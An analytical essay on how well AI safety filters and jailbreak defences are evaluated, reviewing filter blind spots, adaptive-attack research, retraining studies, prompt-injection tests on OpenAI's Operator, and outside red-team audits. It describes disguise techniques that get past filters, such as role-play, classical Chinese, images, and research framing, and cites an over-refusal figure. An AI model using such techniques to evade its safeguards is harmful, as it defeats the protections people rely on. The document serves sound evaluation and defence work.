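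The last column of the table below shows a partial blind spot, a family of attacks that the filter scores as slightly more suspicious than ordinary traffic. It assumes that scores in every group follow bell curves of equal width and that this family's average is one standard deviation above the average for harmless requests. The known attacks average 4.9 standard deviations above harmless requests, as the 99% figure implies.

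| Harmless requests refused | Known attacks blocked | New family, scored like harmless traffic | New family, slightly more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | nearly all | 50% | 84% |

A developer who watches only the known attacks would see a small improvement from the first row to the second and might think it worth doubling the number of refusals. Even at 5%, which would make the product very annoying to use, about three-quarters of the milder family still gets through. None of the settings in the table is acceptable against either family.

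The developer wouldn't have found the problem by testing on a larger collection of known attacks. With 20,000 of them, the bound shrinks to about one point, but recall on the new family is still 0.5%. Overall recall depends on how often attackers use that family. If one attack in ten belongs to it, overall recall falls from 99% to 89%, and if half do, it falls to about 50%. Attackers who learn which family works have every reason to use it, so overall recall keeps falling while the filter and its test results stay the same.

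Developers can fairly reply that the example describes one filter with one threshold, and that it applies to a whole system only if the other layers miss the same attacks. But an attacker can search for attacks that get past every layer, and needs to find only one family of them.

### Which failure does more harm

Image recognition is a good field for comparing the two failures, because thousands of researchers had tuned their models against the same public test sets for years. Many of them suspected that the published accuracies no longer reflected how well the models really performed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used collections. They took pictures from the same sources as the originals and gave human labellers nearly the same instructions.

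They split the difference between the old score and the new one into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which comes from having tuned models on the old test set;
- the distribution gap, which comes from any difference in kind between the old pictures and the new;
- the generalization gap, which is the luck of the draw in the new sample.

Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures, which kept sampling error to about one point, too little to explain the drop.

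To tell the other two parts apart, Recht and colleagues compared old models with recent ones, which came after years of additional tuning on the same test pictures. The recent models' advantage grew on the new pictures, though it should have shrunk if reuse had caused the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older model's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking hardly changed.

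The distribution gap was surprisingly sensitive to how the test pictures were selected. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed in the share of labellers who had agreed that a picture showed the labelled object. Compared with the original test, models averaged about 2 points better on the set with the most agreement and about 12 points worse on the set that most closely matched the original's level of agreement. This seemingly minor choice of pictures moved the results by about 14 points, more than the researchers could attribute to years of tuning on a public test.

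They could not rule out that test-set reuse had lowered every model's new score by about the same amount, which would still leave recent models ahead. Ruling that out would require a second test set drawn at the same time as the first and kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

For safety filters, I also expect changed attacks to do more harm than reuse of the test set, and by a wider margin. Recht and colleagues tried hard to keep their new pictures similar to the old ones, and classifier accuracy on ImageNet still fell by 11 points or more, whereas attackers deliberately make their new attacks different from the old ones.

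However, reusing a test set is riskier for filters than it was for image models, for two reasons. First, attack collections often have far fewer than 10,000 independent items, and the possible error from reuse grows as the sample shrinks. Second, image researchers trained on one set of pictures and tested on another, whereas a filter team has good reason to add every attack that gets through to the next round of training. If that attack also stays in the test set, recall on it mostly measures memorization.

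The image results are also partly encouraging for developers. If models that do better on the old test also do better on the new one, then steady work on known attacks should help against unknown ones, even if the absolute figures are too high. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this pattern, in which each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. The new test set is just harder, so every classifier's score drops and the order stays the same. An attack that is merely a harder version of a known one may well behave like this. But an attacker who works on a particular filter looks for inputs on which that filter is weak, rather than raising a difficulty that all filters share. Such an attacker may find a more serious weakness in a filter that performs better on average than in one that performs worse.

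### How researchers came to test defences

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. During the 2010s, researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples and tested them on the attacks known at the time, but others quickly broke them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a proper test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which somebody builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and staying within the limits the defender claims it covers. If the defender then changes the defence, a new adaptive attack has to take the change into account. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which a researcher uses after the model is finished. By this standard, red-teaming tests only the version of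 the filter that was attacked.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains why random testing is a poor substitute for adversarial testing. An average, such as a filter's recall, is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples, but security depends on the worst case. In the paper's example, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an adversary searches for one deliberately.

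Carlini and colleagues also warn against relying on existing attacks, even ones that worked well against earlier systems. Their creators adapted them to earlier defences, so they may do badly against a new defence even if it is weak. Resisting them is "necessary but not sufficient", in the paper's words. The same is largely true of the regression tests that developers run on old jailbreaks. A failure is a serious warning, but a pass shows only that the old jailbreak is still blocked.

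Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They still got past all thirteen of the recently published defences they examined, most of which had been tested with such attacks. The original teams had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded with well-known tools and close attention to each defence. They found that most of the thirteen gave no more protection than the undefended model.

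The result is striking because the defenders believed in adaptive testing, did it, and still overestimated their defences. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they reported on every defence they had picked, so the result doesn't come from leaving out defences that held.

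*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking a test of a defence by running it on a copy of the defence with a known weakness inserted. If the test misses that weakness, its failure to find one in the real defence is little evidence that the real defence is robust.

How much of this applies to a commercial safety filter is debatable. The thirteen defences all claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, which Tramèr and colleagues had. Someone attacking a commercial assistant sees answers and refusals but not the scores, and may lose the account after too many attempts. Carlini and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that a defender should not rely on keeping the design secret. But secrecy probably slows attackers down, which is a large part of what Anthropic says its filters are for. Carlini and colleagues also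 say that critics should hold a defence only to its stated claims. Anthropic does not claim to stop every single-answer jailbreak, so finding one does not refute its claims.

In other respects language models make the defender's position worse. With images, researchers could at least agree on what counted as an attack, such as changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning for language models, argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, which makes progress difficult to track. For jailbreaks, nobody can write down the full set of permitted inputs, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. This also undermines bounds on sampling error, which require a sample from a defined population, because nobody can sample from "all jailbreaks that someone might think of". *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025)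 reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past jailbreak defences that had looked robust on fixed sets of attacks.

### Does a threshold overfit?

Tuning a threshold carries only a limited risk of overfitting, though critics often accuse developers of it. A threshold is a single number, so adjusting it can fit a test set only so closely. Dwork and colleagues show the general point that if a sample is large enough to give reliable results for every option in a limited class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses among them before or after seeing the data. The settings of one threshold are such a class, and the inequality at the start of this section provides the guarantee. The developer can reuse the same 200 attacks every day for a year, and the bound stays at 9.6 points as long as only the threshold changes.

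A threshold can overfit slightly when it is tuned on very few attacks. Suppose 12 new attacks from one family arrive, and the developer lowers the threshold just far enough to block them all. Measured recall is 100%, but the threshold now sits at the lowest of the 12 scores. The next attack from that family is as likely as any of the others to score lowest of the 13, so it has a one in 13 chance of getting through, and expected recall is about 92%. The error shrinks as more reports come in, and with 200 attacks expected recall is 99.5%.

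Retraining is different because a modern filter has so many adjustable parameters that, given the same 12 attacks, it can learn either what makes them harmful or some accident of wording that they share. Either way it would score 100% on the 12, and no calculation based on them can show which it learned. To find out, the developer needs held-out attacks, which are used neither to train the filter nor to choose it. Even these become a less reliable test each time the team retrains the filter in response to the last result. Generating a thousand variations of each attack, as Peng and colleagues did, makes it harder for the filter to rely on accidents of wording, but it doesn't produce a thousand independent attacks.

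Critics can reasonably describe retraining as overfitting, at least when the developer tests the filter on the same attacks that guided the retraining. A threshold tuned on known attacks fails mainly because of blind spots, and retraining can remove a blind spot only after someone has found and reported an example.

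## Whether a fix holds against attacks it was not built on

When Young tested downloadable filters on newly written prompts, the most accurate filter fell from 91% correct to 34%. A Chinese security company retrained its own filter each time a new threat appeared, and that filter later scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on published attacks it had not been trained on. Critics of tuning and developers can each cite one of these results, but most of the conflict is explained by how far the attacks in each test differed from the attacks in training.

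### The drop on newly written prompts

Of Young's 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections that filter developers could have seen, and the other 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. The drop for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was 6.5 points, the smallest among the nine filters for which Young gives both figures.

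These figures are accuracies, though, and the two groups have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public group contains 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new group contains 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. A filter that blocks almost nothing still gets nearly all 500 harmless public prompts right. Recall on each group can be calculated from Young's totals to within a few points, because the only missing detail is how each filter handled the 10 harmless new prompts.

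| Filter | Accuracy, public → new | Recall on public prompts | Recall on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B catches about a fifth of harmful prompts, whether they are old or new. Its 26-point gap appeared only because the public group held so many harmless prompts. For the three strongest filters, the gap is real and large.

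A small gap between a filter's catch rates on public and new prompts doesn't show that the filter works well, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Young gives the gap too much weight in suggesting that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where people expect new attacks. IBM's larger filter catches about as many of the new prompts and far more of the public ones, and it passes 88% of harmless prompts, compared with 66% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

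It is less clear how much weight to give the strong filters' fall. Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points either way, which is too small to explain a drop of more than 50. But over half of the new prompts use one of two styles, posing as research or as corporate business, so the set is narrower than its size suggests. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to work.

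The labels are a more serious problem. The prompts that Young says a filter should block include a question about which household chemicals nobody should mix and a plea for a late refund. Most developers would want their filter to let both through. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with each other, but a developer with a different policy can reasonably disagree with all of them. Some of the lost recall therefore comes from differences in policy, and measuring how much would require reviewing the 135 prompts one by one.

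Young suggests that public prompts may have leaked into the filters' training data, so that the high scores partly reflect memorization. This is plausible for Qwen3Guard, but Young concedes that the gap can't prove it, since a difference in prompt style could produce the same gap. Leakage also can't have helped every filter much, because about 46% of the jailbreaks in the largest public collection got through across all ten filters, even though those jailbreaks dated from 2022 and 2023. An easy test would be to reword the public prompts without changing their meaning, because a filter that relied on memorization would then do worse.

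### A filter retrained within a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company, Sangfor Technologies, has updated its filter, a small language model, since April 2026. A round of retraining starts when staff confirm that the filter is missing either a new disguise for familiar requests or a kind of harm it was never trained on. Staff learn of new disguises from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and forums. To find new kinds of harm, the system looks for groups of at least 30 similar conversations that are far from anything in the training data, and a person decides whether each group matters.

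The rest of the round is mostly automatic:

1. Language models turn at least 30 examples of the problem into about 4,000 training items, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless items are on the same subject, so the filter can't pass the test by recognising the topic.
2. Another program checks the labels and the coverage, and sends faulty items back.
3. The current filter classifies each item eight times. The system keeps everything the filter got wrong or was unsure about, and only some of what it found easy.
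4. The system trains a new filter from the original base model on the items kept from this round and all earlier ones.
5. It tests the new filter and decides whether to release it.

The decision uses the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of blocked items that are truly harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Sangfor releases the filter if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data. Otherwise it runs an extra training stage that penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. After two failures, a person takes over.

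A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the data-writing models handled badly. The repairs changed scores on six general safety tests by about three points at most, mostly upwards.

An F1 of 95 is a demanding pass mark, but lower scores can make a filter look better than it is. About two-thirds of the items in the role-play test set are harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would score 80. Sangfor's original filter scored 84 on that set while wrongly blocking 67% of the harmless role-play.

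The F1 scores of 92 to 97 come from three collections of attacks that Ming and colleagues took or reproduced from other researchers' papers. These collections contain no harmless items, so precision is perfect and F1 is higher than recall. Converted to recall, the scores mean the final filter blocked 86% to 94% of the attacks, up from 56% to 70% for the original filter.

One collection rewrites requests in classical Chinese, another uses role-play and the third uses formal logic. Sangfor had already run a retraining round on each of these disguises, so although the filter's training had not included these particular attacks, it had included thousands of others that worked in much the same way. The result shows that a repair can cover other people's versions of a known technique, but not that it can cover an unknown one. This is still useful, because many attackers will copy a published method.

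### What one repair does for the next threat

Ming and colleagues also published results from a harder test, though they give them little emphasis. They scored every version of the filter on all six threats in the study, including threats that version had not yet been built on.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original filter | Just before its own round | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
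| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

On average, a round raised the F1 score on its own threat by 34 points and the score on each later threat by about 2 points. In four of the 15 cases, the score on a later threat fell.

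That average understates the method a little, because nobody would expect training on gambling to help a filter spot false claims about borders. The three disguises are more comparable, since each hides familiar requests. Training on classical Chinese raised the role-play score by 2.7 points and lowered the mathematical score by 0.6. Training on role-play raised the mathematical score by 2.1. On the collections from other researchers, the equivalent gains were 3 to 7 points. Some of the improvement therefore transferred between disguises, but far too little to make the next repair unnecessary.

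In the role-play round, the extra training stage raised the score by 1 to 5 points on all five threats the filter had already been exposed to. On mathematical notation, which was new to the filter, the score fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This looks like overfitting, but the fall may be chance, because in the first round the same stage raised the score on a new threat by about 2 points.

The system also depends on somebody noticing the threat. Ming and colleagues compared it with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains a filter only when a detector flags unusual-looking input. False claims about territory look like ordinary sentences, so the detector never flagged them, and AdaptiveGuard's score on them stayed at 19.

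### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Sangfor repairs one weakness at a time. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a filter against a program that keeps generating new attacks. The program's pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200 during the experiment. The filter started as a copy of Qwen3Guard. In each round, the program attacks the current filter, which then trains on the results. The program also disguises harmless requests in the same ways, so the filter can't treat a disguise as proof of harm.

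Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of training altogether, which makes this the most direct test of transfer among these studies.

| How the filter was trained | Success rate of attacks from unseen families |
|---|---|
| On 50 strategies, at the start of the comparison | 54% |
| Longer, on the same 50 strategies | 49% |
| On a growing pool that did not respond to the current filter | 38% |
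| On a growing pool that did respond to it | 26% |

Training on a wider range of attacks helped a good deal, whereas more training on the same attacks made little difference. This is the best evidence for the developers' position, because it suggests that a filter can learn something general about disguised requests if it is trained on enough kinds of disguise. Lack of variety may also explain why Sangfor's single-threat rounds transferred so little. Even so, about half of the attacks that worked at the start still worked at the end.

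The same experiments also support the critics. Qwen3Guard blocked 98.2% of the undisguised requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack program, which had up to 60 tries at each request, then got 99.7% of them past the same filter, using fewer than three tries on average. The program also did well against earlier versions of Qi and colleagues' own filter. With 150 strategies, it succeeded 84% of the time against the version trained on 50.

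The final filter's recall averaged 95.0% on nine public test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. Its false positive rate was close to zero on ordinary harmless prompts but 20% on a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. When Qi and colleagues left the disguised harmless requests out of training, recall went up, but the false positive rate on the alarming-sounding questions rose to 41%, so a team that looked only at recall would have picked the worse filter.

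Qi and colleagues built both the attacker and the filter, and decided how to group the attacks into families. Families with different names may have a lot in common. Nobody outside the team tried to break the finished filter in these tests, so the 26% doesn't show how well the filter would hold up against someone who set out to beat it.

### OpenAI's Operator and its successors

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early case of a commercial developer testing a fix on attacks it already knew. Operator was an agent that used a web browser for its user. One of its main risks was prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in a web page or email against the user's wishes. OpenAI trained the model to resist such instructions and added a monitor, a separate model that watches the screen and pauses the agent if it detects an injection.

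To check the training, OpenAI put together 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without any protection, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% in its final version. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand, found only one truly concerning, and reported that the monitor caught it.

With so few scenarios, a measured 23% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 40%, even if the scenarios are independent. Because the scenarios all came from past failures, this was only a regression test. One catch also provides very little evidence about the monitor's recall.

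OpenAI kept the monitor when it moved Operator to its o3 model, but new attacks kept appearing. The Decoder reported that in December 2025 the company updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, another of its products, after its own automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections. Nearly a year of fixes since Operator's release had evidently not covered that class. To its credit, OpenAI was searching for new attacks itself instead of waiting for reports.

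More recent figures are much lower. For the three GPT-5.6 models, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI ran the tests itself and had trained the models on attacks from its own automated attacker, so the figures don't show how the models would do against other people's attacks. Similarly, Anthropic's block rate of over 99% after the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 covers only the technique that the repair was built on.

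### Refusals that the model would have made anyway

Young, Ming and Qi and their colleagues all tested filters without the main model. When a developer tests a whole assistant, a refusal may come from the filter or the main model, and a single refusal rate combines the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When a filter blocks a request, it replaces the answer with a fixed message, so testers can count those messages and then count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses.

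They put WildGuard, one of the filters Young tested, in front of two downloadable models and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition.

| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
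| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can't happen in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. It can happen in a test if the software gives the filter the wrong text. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions side by side without marking which is which. This makes the mistake a risk, but they did not find any published result that it had inflated.

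The filter's share of refusals still doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same attacks without the filter. The filter had blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks, but adding it reduced successful attacks by only 9 to 20 per 100. So about a third to two-thirds of its blocks stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the rest stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. These proportions are rough because the models don't answer the same way every time.

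A model that refuses most attacks on its own can hide the fact that a filter is useless. When the requests were in images, a filter that can read images blocked 99 out of 100, and one that reads only text blocked none. Yet one of the two models tested produced 100 refusals behind the image-reading filter and 91 behind the text filter. A developer who saw only those totals might conclude that the filters were about equally good. The other model was more willing to answer. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text filters, and 2% with the image-reading filter.

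The same confusion can affect claims about repairs. If a company releases a retrained filter together with an updated model and the assistant then refuses more attacks, the filter may have contributed nothing to the improvement. Developers could avoid this confusion with almost no extra work by reporting results for each layer separately, as Sharma and colleagues did for a sample of bounty attacks.

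### What separates the good results from the poor ones

How similar the test attacks are to the training attacks explains most of the differences in results. Filters do well on fresh examples of a disguise they were trained on, regardless of who wrote them, and Peng and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. They do badly on new disguises unless their training covered many different ones, and even then a good share of attacks get through. Attackers who can keep trying succeed even more often, as Qwen3Guard's results on HarmBench show.

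The comparison is rough, because these studies use different measures, different ideas of harm and different tolerances for false alarms. A randomised experiment on one live filter would settle the question much better:

1. Outside testers collect attacks on the filter and sort them into 40 families before the developer sees any.
2. They pick 20 families at random, give those to the developer and keep the other 20 secret.
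3. The developer repairs the filter in its usual way.
4. The testers set the old and new filters to the same false positive rate, on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that sound alarming.
5. They run fresh attacks from all 40 families against both filters, and count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals.

The main result is the gain in recall on the secret families divided by the gain on the disclosed ones. A ratio near 1 would mean that repairs protect against attacks nobody has reported, and a ratio near 0 that each repair covers little more than the family it was built on. The ratio in Sangfor's rounds is about 0.07, using F1 scores instead of recall and including the unrelated kinds of harm. Twenty secret families would be just about enough, since if the gain had a standard deviation of 20 points across families, the average would be accurate to about 9 points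 either way.

Random selection makes the secret families resemble the disclosed ones as a group, but real attackers have no reason to use similar attacks. So the testers should also give new red-teamers equal time against each filter, without telling them which one they are attacking. If the repaired filter takes them much longer to beat, the repair blocks more than the attacks it was built on.

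## Why outside testers find what internal teams miss

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023 and has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked. The developers have their own red teams, which can see filter scores and model internals that outsiders can't. People usually attribute the outsiders' success to their different knowledge, freedom to define harm for themselves, lack of a release date, greater numbers or longer conversations. Some of these advantages may depend on independence, but a developer could get the others by spending more on its own testing.

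### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers to requests about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the later one took over seven hours and required the team to invent a jailbreak.

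Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave similar comparisons in a talk that December. The table combines those comparisons (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*) with the one above.

| What differs between the two tests | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Developer, among the latest models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
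| Subject: other harmful content or biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The increase from minutes to hours shows that a developer can make an expert's work much harder. It doesn't show that the whole industry did so in six months, because the two unnamed systems may have come from different companies, and models from different developers differed about tenfold at a single point in time. The institute also cautions that it measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it. It expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

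More recent results are less detailed. In February 2026 the institute reported an automated attack on safety filters that developers had deployed. The New York Times reported in May that the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is a long time compared with the earlier tests outside biology, but one result on one model doesn't establish a trend.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. Some outside testers may therefore have succeeded because a developer chose to put little effort into a particular safeguard, rather than because outsiders had any special advantage.

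### Different knowledge

Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and a different perspective, which help them think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI products at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 ways round the safeguards in two days, The Decoder reports in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in any of four languages other than English.

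A team that tests mostly in English could easily miss problems in other languages, but a company can hire testers who speak those languages. The two-day exercise had no comparison group of company testers, so it can't show that outsiders found more than insiders would have.

The institute's 10-minute jailbreak is evidence against this explanation, at least for that system, because the weakness was already public and the developer's staff could have looked it up. The seven-hour jailbreak more likely depended on special knowledge. By then the institute had practised on systems from many developers, while a company's red team works mostly on its own products. People with this experience are harder to hire than biologists or translators, because much of it concerns weaknesses that other companies haven't published.

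An exercise in summer 2025 came closer to isolating the effect of a fresh set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, so both sets of testers had plenty of money, skill and experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises the results:

- Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse with little resistance.
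- It rated another OpenAI model, o3, as better aligned than its own models.
- OpenAI found Claude models more prone than its own to certain jailbreaks.
- In tests for false statements, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models.

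We can learn little about safety filters from this exercise, because Anthropic ran its tests with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). A filter in the product might have caught a request that GPT-4.1 answered in the tests. We also can't tell from the results how many of the weaknesses each developer already knew about. OpenAI (2025) described the purpose as making sure that each company's models keep facing "new and challenging scenarios", which is a good reason to exchange tests even if neither team is better than the other. A tester that sells its own products can still find real weaknesses in another company's, as Amazon did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

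### Freedom to define harm

A developer tests whether its filters block the requests it has decided they should block, while an outsider can try any request that seems harmful. Davies says this explains why a model may look robust in its developer's safety document, but people quickly post embarrassing failures online. The public tries many subjects beyond the few the developer has concentrated on, such as biological weapons. The 30-fold difference in the table between biological misuse and other harmful content suggests how much easier those other subjects can be.

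Such a failure may fall outside what a filter was built to catch. A filter that covers only biological weapons, for example, isn't meant to catch abusive language. But the institute also found gaps within defended subjects, where some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer would want to know about those gaps even under its own definition of harm.

Grading matters as much as the choice of subject. In late 2025 a campaign group tested ten or so popular chatbots—

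among them ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI—with simulated users who were planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* gives the results. On average the chatbots provided "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time, and Meta AI did so in 97% of its responses. Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. One of Engadget's examples is a campus map from ChatGPT, which is harmless to nearly everyone who asks for one and alarming after a question about school violence. A developer that grades each answer by itself would probably pass the map, and a tester who grades the conversation would not.

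### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The same disagreement appears in the most prominent outside test of 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling their developers. It released its report on 18 November.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two assistants to a scenario meant to cause mass casualties and two to one meant to cause economic harm. They combined the assistants' answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans, then checked what they safely could through research, site visits and experts. They got past the safeguards of all four assistants and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans largely viable,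 although some details were wrong. It withheld the prompts and did not say which assistant produced which result.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected to something less harmful. GAO replied that its investigators had still got what they were after. Both can be true, because a refusal rate counts individual prompts and doesn't measure whether an attacker ends up with a finished plan.

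The companies' replies raised several objections:

- OpenAI said that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that its GPT-6 models were considerably safer, as Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports. Google also pointed out that GAO had used earlier models.
- Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison with people working without AI, and so no measure of how much the assistants had helped.
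- OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it applies different moderation to different accounts, and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

Anthropic's objection is the most serious for any claim about real-world danger. GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were available online, but that work that could have taken weeks or months had taken hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic asked for a baseline, GAO replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The time saving is therefore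 GAO's untested judgement. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the assistants.

The objection about older versions is weaker, because almost any audit that takes months to publish will describe an older model. OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 responses and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more or gave safer answers. But this is a regression test on prompts that investigators had adapted to a different model, and they would have changed those prompts if they had met Astra's refusals.

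OpenAI's review also shows how much definitions of harm can differ. According to FedScoop, OpenAI found that three of the 325 responses, under 1%, fell short of its policies, and said that Astra refused the prompts behind them. GAO concluded from the same test that the safeguards had failed, because it judged the plan its investigators could assemble. An internal team that checks each answer against company policy could miss the problem GAO was looking for.

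Working covertly also let GAO test account-level monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Neither scenario involved biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the audit is weak evidence about the strict filters developers build for those subjects.

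### No release date to protect

Unlike an outside tester, a developer that finds a serious weakness just before launch has to pay for the delay. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that without hard constraints, companies can easily persuade themselves to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and resigned in October 2026, wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in a statement that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

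Both men know the industry well, but Hobbhahn's company sells outside evaluations. Neither statement includes an example of a company cutting short its tests of a safety filter and an outsider then finding what the missing tests would have caught.

The 10-minute jailbreak also suggests that lack of time doesn't fully explain what internal teams miss. A ten-minute test with a published method would fit into any launch schedule, so the developer's staff had probably either not tried the method or decided to release the model anyway. Outside testers also have deadlines; the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model.

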